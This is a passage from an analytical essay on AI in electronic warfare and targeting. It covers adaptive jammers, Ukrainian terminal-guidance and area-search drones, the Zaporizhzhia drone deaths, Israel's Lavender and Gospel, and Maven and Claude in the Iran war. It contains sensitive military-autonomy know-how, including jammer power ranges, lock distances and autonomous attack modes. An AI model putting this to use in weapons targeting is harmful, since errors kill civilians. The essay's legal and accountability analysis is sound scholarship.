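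The US Navy's EA-18G Growler jamming aircraft is due to get software that uses machine learning against unknown emitters. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026) reports a $60.1 million order for the upgrade, with work due to finish by February 2029. The Air Force finished operational testing of its wide-area jamming aircraft in July 2025, but *EA-37B Compass Call Rehost*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), says the evaluation will be classified.

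Jammers that invent waveforms in combat still seem to be mostly in development, although secrecy makes this hard to judge. Bronk reports that the Air Force's spectrum warfare wing has made some progress with the technique. He says a serious obstacle is that allied aircraft carry libraries of friendly signals and may presume that an unknown signal is hostile. Those libraries would not include a waveform that a friendly jammer composed seconds ago, so it could interfere with allied sensors or make the jammer look like an enemy.

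### When jamming counts as an attack

Armed forces call much of this work "electromagnetic attack", but the legal meaning of "attack" is narrower. Article 49 requires an act of violence, and many lawyers consider an operation violent if its effects can reasonably be expected to include injury to people or damage to things. Lawless and Nasu, in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024), conclude that jamming is generally not an attack, because its effects are temporary and destroy nothing. Jamming intended to make aircraft collide would be an attack. They consider the law unsettled when a collision is foreseeable but unintended.

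Nijs considers a case of this kind in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). State Beta sends GPS-guided drones against State Alpha's military headquarters. Alpha jams GPS over a wide area, and one drone veers off course into an apartment building, killing civilians. Beta has not breached the rule of distinction, since it aimed at a headquarters. Nijs argues that Alpha has carried out an attack, because it expected at least some of the drones to crash.

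Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, takes the opposing view and calls such a defence "parrying". He argues that Alpha attacked nobody, because it only turned Beta's violence aside and did not choose where it would land. Nijs replies that the test is whether harm was foreseeable, and that harm can be foreseeable even if Alpha does not control where the drones fall.

Nijs has the better argument. If Alpha had shot the drones down, lawyers would treat harm from the falling debris as incidental harm from Alpha's own attack. A jammed drone that comes down with its warhead intact is at least as dangerous. Boothby's reading would spare a hurried defender from working out where each drone might land, but the duty to take precautions already requires only what is feasible. Nijs's rule still permits the defence, but Alpha must weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of protecting its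 headquarters, and consider guns or lasers if they are available and would do less damage. The advantage of jamming may also be smaller than Alpha thinks, since the drones may carry a second navigation system that the jamming does not affect.

The same waveform may or may not legally be an attack, depending on what happens to the thing that loses the signal. Jamming a radio link between two lorries breaks nothing, whereas jamming a drone's navigation over a city may bring the drone down on a street. The jammer's measurements show at most that the signal failed, so people have to settle the legal question beforehand, for a given type of target and area.

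When jamming falls below the threshold for an attack, the rules on proportionality and most of those on precautions do not apply, but some duties remain. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and article 58 requires a party to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of those operations. Simonen (2026), in *Targeting a Satellite*, adds that article 48 requires parties to direct "operations", a wider term than attacks, only against military objectives. The ICRC also reads the First Geneva Convention as forbidding the intentional disruption of a medical unit's communications. Lawless and Nasu object that this is hard to apply, because hospitals don't transmit a special kind of signal and may not use a special frequency.

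### Satellite navigation as the test

Jamming in the Baltic region is an example of foreseeable harm to civilians. Simonen describes almost daily interference with satellite navigation from Gdansk airport to Estonian and Finnish airspace since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Interference has also badly affected civil aviation in Norway's East Finnmark, where Russia's increased activity since late 2024 seems to be a response to Ukrainian drone attacks on bases in the nearby Kola peninsula. The drones are lawful targets, but civilians in countries that are not fighting also lose their navigation. Simonen argues that the rule of distinction protects these civilians too.

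In March 2025 the UN agencies for telecommunications, civil aviation and shipping jointly called on states to protect satellite navigation from harmful interference, so planners can no longer plausibly claim that the disruption surprised them. But a planner who foresees disruption may not foresee a crash. Lawless and Nasu imagine a force that jams a wide area, expecting modern aircraft to fall back on inertial navigation, which tracks their movement without outside signals. They say opinions may divide on whether this is legal. The expectation is reasonable for a single flight, but less so when jamming continues daily over busy routes, because safety then depends on every crew and every backup system coping every time.

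An adaptive jammer could reduce or increase the harm to bystanders. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* notes that adaptive jammers try to use little power and avoid detection, so they may disturb bystanders less than a machine that floods the whole band. However, navigation receivers don't transmit, so the learning loop gets no feedback from them when an airliner loses its signal. Unless people build in a penalty or a limit, nothing steers the system toward waveforms that spare airliners.

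### Limits that a named person can sign

The law is concerned with a jammer's targets and effects, not with who chose the waveform. Even if no person chose it, a named officer can approve limits on targets and effects before the mission. Everything the jammer transmits within those limits could then be attributed to that officer.

| Limit | What a person fixes beforehand | What can still go wrong |
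|---|---|---|
| Permitted bands | The frequencies on which the jammer may transmit | Civilian and military users may share a band |
| Protected-frequency list | Frequencies it must never jam, such as distress channels | The list may be out of date |
| Power limit | The strongest signal it may send | Reach also depends on altitude and terrain |
| Effects ceiling | The largest area and longest time of disruption | The jammer cannot detect receivers that only listen |
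| Recorded signals | What it must store about signals received and sent | The storage may fill up |

American forces already keep restricted-frequency lists, which mark channels that their own jammers must not jam. With an adaptive jammer, they have to rely almost entirely on such limits, because no operator will notice a bad waveform in time to stop it.

Power limits and effects ceilings are closely linked. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so the radius within which a jammer overwhelms a given receiver grows with the square root of its power:

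radius ∝ √power, so area ∝ power

If a 10-watt jammer blocks a given type of receiver out to 10 km, it affects an area of about 314 square kilometres. At 100 watts it reaches about 32 km and affects about 3,140 square kilometres. Hills and the horizon will reduce both figures, but an officer who approves a tenfold increase in power should expect it to affect roughly ten times as many receivers if they are evenly spread.

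The jammer's limits need to sit outside its learning software. Haigh counts more than 1,000 controllable parameters in a single transceiver, far too many to test every combination. A filter that blocks forbidden frequencies is much easier to test because it works the same way whatever waveform the software generates. Separate limits also help investigators determine who is responsible for harm. If the jammer stayed within its limits, the officer who approved them has to answer for that choice. If it exceeded them, investigators can look to the engineers or the unit that loaded the settings.

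Haigh also argues that testers must validate the learning process, because the model they tested will have changed soon after deployment. The ICRC calls for a new legal review after such changes, but this would be hard to carry out because a learning jammer may modify itself several times in one flight. As a workable compromise, lawyers could review the jammer's limits and learning method together and repeat the review when people change either, though they would still not know how the jammer will act within those limits.

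No aircraft can store an hour of data at the rate in Haigh's example, one petabyte a minute (about 17 gigabytes every millisecond), so engineers must decide in advance which fragments to keep. An investigator would need at least the signal that triggered each response, the classification and its confidence, the waveform sent, the limits in force, and the jammer's time and position. If nobody specifies these before the flight, the only evidence that could explain the jamming will probably be gone by the time the aircraft lands.

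### Explaining what a signal is

A match in a threat library is fairly easy to explain. The software can show that the frequency, pulse pattern and power fit a certain radar, and an analyst can check each one. The method doesn't work on a signal that isn't in the library. In early 2022, American F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern border did not always identify Russian air-defence radars, which were operating in wartime modes that NATO had never recorded. Bronk quotes the wing's commander, who knew from other intelligence that he was looking at an SA-20 missile battery, although his jet did not identify it. The F-35 recorded the signal, so analysts could link it to a known site.

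Learned classifiers can generalise to new signals, but the reasons for their outputs are harder to check. Haigh recommends a hybrid in which engineers train a large neural network before the mission to extract features from the raw signal, then freeze it. A small classifier that uses these features alongside traditional ones is quick enough to retrain in flight. An analyst can check a traditional feature such as a pulse pattern, but a learned feature may not correspond to anything they would recognise. Haigh says testers should evaluate explainability along with accuracy, learning rate and the system's ability to judge its own confidence.

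The fuller explanation still comes later, from people. According to Bronk, the Royal Air Force found that fairly simple AI tools let it analyse large datasets from one of its aircraft more than 21,000 per cent faster. At that rate, a week's work takes about 48 minutes. The software strips out familiar signals, and analysts then compare the few unfamiliar ones with other intelligence. This is fast enough to correct the library before the next sortie, but far too slow to correct it before the jammer's next pulse.

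A high accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a classifier recognises 99 per cent of the radars it is looking for and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other emitters. If an area contains one such radar and 199 other emitters, the classifier will flag about three, two of them wrongly. A jammer that responds to these false alarms may waste a few seconds transmitting noise.

### Harpy and other weapons that home on radar

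The same mistake can kill when a weapon homes on radar. Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, is a small drone that carries a warhead. It flies to an area, circles while it searches for radar emissions, and dives onto a radar that matches its settings. No person approves the specific target, so Harpy is an autonomous weapon system by the usual definition, and it was in service long before the current interest in AI. With an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon Patriot wrongly identified in 2003, a crew usually detects an emitter first and then fires the missile at it.

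Harpy's classification problem is simpler than a jammer's because its makers and users can restrict it to a short list of military radars. An air-defence radar is a military objective, much as an incoming missile is, so lawyers can settle the question of distinction early. Proportionality is harder to assess in advance because a radar signal doesn't show whether civilians are nearby, and a mobile radar that was in a field during planning may be beside a clinic when the weapon arrives. To limit civilian harm, planners have to rely on where they let the weapon search and for how long.

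The time pressure here is partly a design choice. Harpy can circle for hours, long enough for a person to check the target, but with the original model nobody can intervene after launch. Harop, a later weapon from the same manufacturer, has a camera and a radio link that let an operator approve or abort the strike. The enemy can jam that link, which is one reason to build a weapon that doesn't need it. A commander who chooses Harpy for that reason gives up the chance to intervene after launch, and should have to show that the area, the time and the list of radars were narrow enough to make intervention unnecessary.

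Adaptive jamming could also lead to friendly fire, which goes beyond the interference between allies that Bronk describes. If a force sets its radar-homing weapons to treat unknown emissions as hostile, those weapons could attack a friendly aircraft or ship that emits a newly composed waveform. Investigators would need recordings from both machines to understand the incident.

### Whether jamming needs less explanation

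The usual argument for holding jammers to a lower standard is that their effects are reversible. Simonen notes that communications can return to normal once the jammer is off. The argument is a good one when a ship briefly jams a missile's seeker over open water, because the target is obvious, the ship would otherwise be hit, and a mistake would do little harm.

The fact that jamming can be reversed is a poor reason to ask for less explanation when people depend on the signal at that moment. Defense One's *Navy EA-18Gs over Iran, Venezuela show rise in aerial electronic attack* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is using its Growlers more than ever, and Army Recognition says they suppressed Venezuelan air defences during a special forces operation. Such jamming may break nothing, but it is meant to let other aircraft through, and turning the radar back on afterwards does not undo what those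 aircraft did. The commander should explain the jamming as part of the operation it supports, including who was relying on the defences.

Jamming an air defence can also make it more dangerous to bystanders. The Tornado's crew died partly because a Patriot battery received no reply to its IFF query, and a jammer could block such replies without damaging any equipment. Disrupting air-traffic control or satellite navigation raises similar concerns. A force that plans to jam near a civil air route should be able to state beforehand which services it expects to disrupt, where and for how long, and why a narrower band or less power would not be enough.

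## Drones that finish an attack after the link is lost: Ukraine

Jamming has also changed the weapons that armies use it against. Many attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target while watching live video from the drone's camera. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio, so a jammer can stop the pilot from steering the drone or seeing where it is going.

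The link is hardest to keep in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is far from its pilot, close to any jammer guarding the target, and low enough for trees or buildings to block the signal. If the video fails there, the drone will usually miss. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024, excited about the weapon, and left six months later "a bit disillusioned". He described standard FPVs as highly susceptible to jamming.

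One remedy for jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. The other remedy is terminal guidance, software on the drone that steers it through the last part of the attack. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia and Ukraine have both put more effort into this kind of machine vision since at least mid-2023, and Ukraine did so because its drones kept losing their signal.

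### From lock to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew the drone with a control stick and selected a car that an employee was driving. A red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on and was tracking the car in the camera's picture. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car, correcting its course. In combat, the attack would continue even if the link dropped at any time after the red flash.

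The time that passes without human input is easy to calculate:

time without human input = distance left at the last input / speed

The TFL-1 takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 60 km/h covers in 30 seconds. *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons* (Euromaidan Press) gives that speed for a Russian attack drone. *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (Euromaidan Press) puts the autonomous part of such flights at 100 to 1,000 metres.

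| Distance left | Time at 60 km/h | Time at 120 km/h | How far a pedestrian walks in the longer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 6 s | 3 s | 8 m |
| 500 m | 30 s | 15 s | 42 m |
| 1,000 m | 60 s | 30 s | 84 m |

If the link drops at the moment of the lock, the pilot's last chance to decide comes then, up to a minute before impact. A lorry driving at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds. The software can follow it that far, so the pilot's judgement that the lorry is a military objective may still hold. But the pilot's judgement about civilian harm may be out of date, because the lorry was on an empty road at the time and may now be beside a bus queue.

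The pilot also loses the best view of the target. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A five-metre lorry seen from the side is about 11 pixels long at 500 metres and about 110 at 50 metres. A red cross on its side would be invisible at 500 metres and probably obvious at 50, but by then only the software receives the picture. A reconnaissance drone overhead can make up for this, if there is one and its own link works.

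### Which object the operator chose

Manufacturers and reporters describe several kinds of drone as autonomous, although their operators make quite different decisions.

| Design | What the operator decides | What the software decides | Whether the decision covers the object hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | To attack one object seen on the screen | How to reach it | Yes, unless the lock slips to something else |
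| Reacquisition | To attack one object seen on the screen | Which object in view is the one it lost | Only if the match is correct |
| Area search | To attack a class of target in a certain place | Which object to hit | Only as a member of the class |

With tracking, the operator has chosen a particular vehicle and the software only has to follow it. The software can still lose the vehicle, for example when smoke drifts across the picture or a similar vehicle passes in front. The operator's choice may also be less independent than it seems. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), quote someone who praises the technology because AI detects a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the user may not see it at all. The Fourth Law's test chief told NPR that humans select the target. A person who accepts a box around something they can't make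 out does select the target, but mostly by approving the software's recommendation.

If a target drives behind a row of trees, the drone needs a stored description of it to find it again. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a news report, quotes a description of a guidance system with its own "memory bank" in addition to tracking. Finding the target gets harder the longer it is hidden, because the area it could be in grows with the square of that time. A lorry at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 22 metres after two seconds, a circle of about 1,500 square metres. After four seconds the circle is about 6,200 square metres. If it contains two lorries of the same model, the software may pick the wrong one, and nobody can correct it once the link is lost.

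With area search, no person sees the object before the drone attacks it. The best-known Ukrainian case is a 2024 test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, described to New Scientist in June 2026. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered 'Terminator' Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers. He said that "everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

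If the drones worked as Kokhanovskyy described, whoever launched them had decided that every person in that area was a lawful target and would remain one. That may be true of a trench during an assault, but wounded soldiers, medics and soldiers trying to surrender are protected, and a drone looking for people might not distinguish them from lawful targets. The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and that Ukraine officially has no such weapons in service.

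*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses "last mile" autonomy to describe both weapons that select a target within narrow parameters people have already set and weapons that use autonomy as a fallback when the link fails. It argues that the concerns about both are generally limited to reliability, predictability and mistakes in targeting. This seems right for a drone that tracks one vehicle. It is less convincing for area search, because even a perfectly reliable lorry detector will also find civilian lorries. The exception is when the class of target is nearly always military, as with the radars that Harpy attacks.

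### What is in service

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. In late 2024, The Christian Science Monitor carried a report that Ukraine had dozens of such systems but used them on only a small proportion of its drones. In July 2026, Axe described their use as widespread, first on short-range FPVs in 2025 and then on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. Middle-strike drones attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine builds millions of FPVs and tens of thousands of middle-strike drones a year, but those totals include drones without the software. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone.

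Most figures for how well the software works come from people with a stake in it. Defense One (2026) reports The Fourth Law's claim that its module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. The most commonly cited figure comes from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes her as saying that autonomous navigation raises the success rate "from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent".

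Bondar is independent of the manufacturers, but according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, her report draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and drone makers. It is therefore closer to a summary of informed opinion than to a controlled trial. The numbers are also imprecise, since a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold, while the same report gives a three- or fourfold increase.

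There is less independent evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. NPR's reporter saw the module follow a moving car at the company's own test site. A Ukrainian drone's video feed, intercepted by the Russian side, is better evidence because the Russians had no obvious reason to exaggerate what a Ukrainian product can do. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* says the recording shows the drone locking on and continuing its attack after losing the signal.

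In these numbers, a success is a drone that reaches whatever it was flying at, whether or not the target was lawful. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, a pilot credits the software with hitting what "appeared to be" a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Training data is another unknown. The TFL-1's neural network learned to recognise vehicles from "hours" of combat footage. Wood and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a South Korean anti-tank missile, because its advertised 800,000 training images would make less than ten hours of film.

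Drones that choose their own targets were still rare in mid-2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published that June, says nobody had yet fielded a drone able to carry out a whole mission by itself, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. On some V2U flights, though, a person had already picked the objective and the software handled only the last stretch.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

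On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which follows an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had sent the drone to that station and left the software to choose the exact target. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

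Investigators think the drone's software was searching for propane tanks, but the drone never reached one. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near people sheltering there. The immediate cause was therefore a navigation failure, which an explanation of how the software recognises propane tanks would not have revealed.

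The human decision to launch these attacks most needs justifying. A petrol station can be a military objective if it supplies an army, but somebody has to judge that for each station, and classifying an object as a "propane tank" doesn't show who uses the fuel. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone strikes on its petrol stations in 24 days that July. The operators also sent an experimental weapon into a city, where any navigation error was likely to end near people. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them, which would mean they were testing it on an inhabited city.

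Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It also reports that no deaths from those attacks have come to light. Ukraine has said that a human must make any decision to strike, but it would have to read that rule very broadly to allow a drone that picks its own target after launch.

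### What is left to examine

A successful attack destroys the drone's computer along with the target. The pilot's station may hold a recording, but only up to the moment the link failed, so it can show what the pilot locked on to but not what the drone hit. An area-search drone with no link sends back nothing. Small Wars Journal warns that such weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny. Kokhanovskyy said there was no video from his drones, so anything he knows about whom they killed must come from another source.

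Investigators learned a lot about the Zaporizhzhia attack from drones that failed. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian officials said some of the drones used in the attack did not detonate. In the wreckage they found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. DroneXL points out that missing antennas prove little, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates on a simple autopilot. However, the officials said the memory was unencrypted, and that they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing what the drone should attack.

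This evidence has two weaknesses. The New York Times photographed modules from two other drones, and its article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so part of the case is inferred from similar aircraft. The code also shows a class of target, but not who chose it or who picked the station. Ukraine holds the wreckage, but the Russian unit presumably knows who made both choices.

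Encryption will probably make this worse. An army has good reason to encrypt its drones so that the enemy can't copy the software, but encryption also shuts out investigators. For its own inquiries, an army can save the important facts on the ground before the link is at risk: the picture at the moment of the lock, the box the pilot approved, the time, the software version, and the names of the pilot and commander. This is feasible because, according to CSIS, a single FPV strike already involves three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision to engage. These records would be enough to attribute the lock to someone, though not to establish what happened afterwards.

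### Accuracy and recall

Supporters of terminal guidance can argue that it carries out a human choice more faithfully than a pilot with a failing radio could. Without such software, a drone that loses its link still comes down somewhere with its warhead. Critics reply that if the drone has locked onto the wrong target, nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. Suppose pilots choose the wrong object one time in 20, and a force launches 100 drones with success rates at the midpoints of Bondar's two ranges.

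| Result of 100 launches | Without guidance (15%) | With guidance (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that reach the chosen object | 15 | 75 |
| Of these, wrong objects | About 1 | About 4 |
| Drones that come down elsewhere | 85 | 25 |

Both sides of this argument are partly right. With guidance, far fewer drones go astray, and the share of hits on wrong objects stays at one in 20. If the force launches as many drones as before, though, it hits five times as many wrong objects. Guidance reduces overall harm if commanders use it to get the same results with fewer drones, but they have little reason to do that in a war where both armies want as many hits as possible.

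How much it matters that pilots can't call off an attack after losing the link depends on how often they would. An artillery shell can't be called back either, and the law has never required that it can be. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, similarly says his drones are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse full of shells. But a shell doesn't follow a lorry into a village, and a drone pilot with a working link gets a much better look at the target in the final seconds. Counting how often pilots break off attacks at that stage would settle much of the argument.

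Once the link drops, the operator can no longer carry out the duty to cancel a mistaken attack. The check before the lock therefore matters more, but jamming gives pilots a reason to make it earlier. A pilot who locks on at 1,000 metres is safer from jamming than one who waits until 300. But at that distance a lorry appears about 5 pixels long instead of 18, and the pilot gives up control for more than three times as long.

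A force can decide what the drone does when it loses sight of its target. It can program the drone to search for something that matches the target, which produces more hits, or to break off and come down in open ground if there is any, which wastes a drone. Only breaking off keeps the attack within what the operator decided, and a commander who chooses to let the drone search should answer for any wrong matches.

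## AI-produced target lists approved by people: Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to help produce lists of targets, and both say that people made the final decisions. An officer at a headquarters can review such a list for as long as the commander allows, whereas a drone pilot in Ukraine loses control of an attack when a jammer cuts the radio link. Decision-support systems like these, with a human in the loop, ought to be safer than a weapon that picks its own targets.

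### Lavender and Gospel

The main account of the Israeli software comes from +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a program of that name that helped the army decide whom to kill in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the findings, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, based on how many of its criteria they met. The list of high scorers reportedly reached 37,000 names at one point.

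Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". A third program, Where's Daddy?, reportedly monitored the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify their account. According to a passage that Progressive Hub quotes, all six had served during the war and had first-hand involvement with the targeting software. Early in the war, according to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. One source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was a man. The sources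 said the army knew that Lavender was wrong about one person in ten.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people still make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long reviewers took and how many names they rejected. For example, if a tenth of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they miss most of the mistakes.

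Little official information has come out since. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, notes that Israel has never officially accepted that it has killed civilians in strikes whose targets AI helped identify.

### What a 20-second check can find

If one name in ten was wrong when the list had 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is a rough estimate because the error rate depends on the cut-off score. A commander who lowers the cut-off adds more names to the list, and less certain ones. Whoever set the cut-off therefore had more influence over who might die than the officer with 20 seconds did.

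Checking that the target is a man does little to correct such a list. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. If 20 of those 100 are women, the check removes them and leaves 80 wrong names out of 980, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8. The other 80 are men, and the reviewer cannot tell them from militants without opening the intelligence file. Some mistakes may also have come from the training data, which according to Fortune included some civil defence workers. Software that learns from such examples may give high scores to similar people.

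The shortage of time was largely the army's choice. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending 30 minutes on each would take 18,500 hours, which 50 officers working eight-hour days could finish in about 46 days, far less time than the war lasted.

Reviewers could have checked whether a man was a militant when his name first appeared on the list, days before the alert that he was home. Only the judgement about civilian harm had to wait for that alert, even if many targets who came home at night could be gone by morning. That judgement needed more care at a family home than almost anywhere else, and a glance to confirm the target's sex does not establish who else is in the house.

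Unlike a Patriot crew, Lavender's reviewers also had access to a usable explanation before the attack, because the raw intelligence showed why a person might be a militant. According to Abraham's sources, the army did not require anyone to read it. Whether an officer could be prosecuted for approving a target without reading it is a separate question that depends partly on what the officer knew.

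### What Maven does

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month.

Maven began as a Pentagon project in 2017. Democracy Now! reports that Google, an early partner, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a protest letter, and that the data company Palantir took over. The original project uses computer vision to find and identify objects in satellite pictures, video and radar data. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those results with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

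Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system works, based on a talk by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The system gathers information on enemy positions from radar signals, images, intercepted communications and other sources, and combines it into one shared picture of the battlefield. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates plans that cover the direction of attack and the weapons to use. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

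Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, also works with Maven. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) says US forces reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran, although President Trump had told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) says it does not directly create targets and instead helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. This difference matters to an investigator because, if Claude only drew attention to sites that analysts had listed years earlier, a mistaken target probably came from the old list.

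Maven's components can fail in different ways. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder its computer vision, and that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly. Snow doesn't affect a planning tool in this way, but if someone enters the wrong building as the target, the tool will plan an efficient strike on it. The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), has said that humans make the final decision on targets.

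### How many reviewers 1,000 targets need

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That sounds too fast for anyone to think, but several people can review different targets at the same time:

reviews running at once = time per review / time between targets

A 30-minute review takes 1,800 seconds, so a headquarters would need about 21 running at any moment.

| Time spent on each target | Reviews at once, first day (one target every 86 s) | Reviews at once, first month (one every 199 s) |
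|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 minutes | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 9 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 72 |

With one reviewer per target and three eight-hour shifts, 21 simultaneous reviews require 63 people. If each target needs an analyst, a lawyer and an officer, they require 189. That is a lot of trained staff, but far fewer than the 2,000 people in the United States' targeting cell for its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

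The attackers also chose when to start the war, so staff could have reviewed many of the first day's targets in advance. A thousand half-hour reviews would take 500 hours, so a single reviewer position staffed around the clock could have completed them in the four weeks before the attack. The pace of the strikes therefore does not show that the targets went unreviewed.

Officials' staffing figures are more worrying. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven, said that a 20-person team using these tools had outperformed the 2,000-person cell of 2003. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A team of 20 working an eight-hour shift on 1,000 targets could spend less than 10 minutes of staff time on each, compared with 16 hours for a cell of 2,000.

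The number of people who worked on the Iranian targets is not public, and a small team is not necessarily careless. Software may gather in seconds the pictures and reports that an analyst once spent a day finding, leaving more time to think about them. But commanders can just as easily use that time to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

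To find out which happened in Iran, an investigator would want to know how many reviewers were on duty, how much time passed between each proposal and its approval, and what share of proposals the reviewers rejected. The Pentagon presumably has most of this information.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Twenty-one good reviews done at the same time would address part of that concern, but not if all the reviewers were reading the same outdated file.

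### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. In a letter of 13 July, some two dozen Democratic senators wrote that the strike reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children (U.S. Senate, 2026). If so, they wrote, it would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, which is a similar total but almost 50 more children.

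The school shared a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard used, and Just Security treats those buildings as a lawful target. American planners apparently believed the school was one of them. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the strike was probably due to an intelligence error on the target list.

Later reports explain how the error could have lasted so long. According to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times, the United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, but the systems involved were not connected and the note did not reach the people choosing targets. Semafor reports that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

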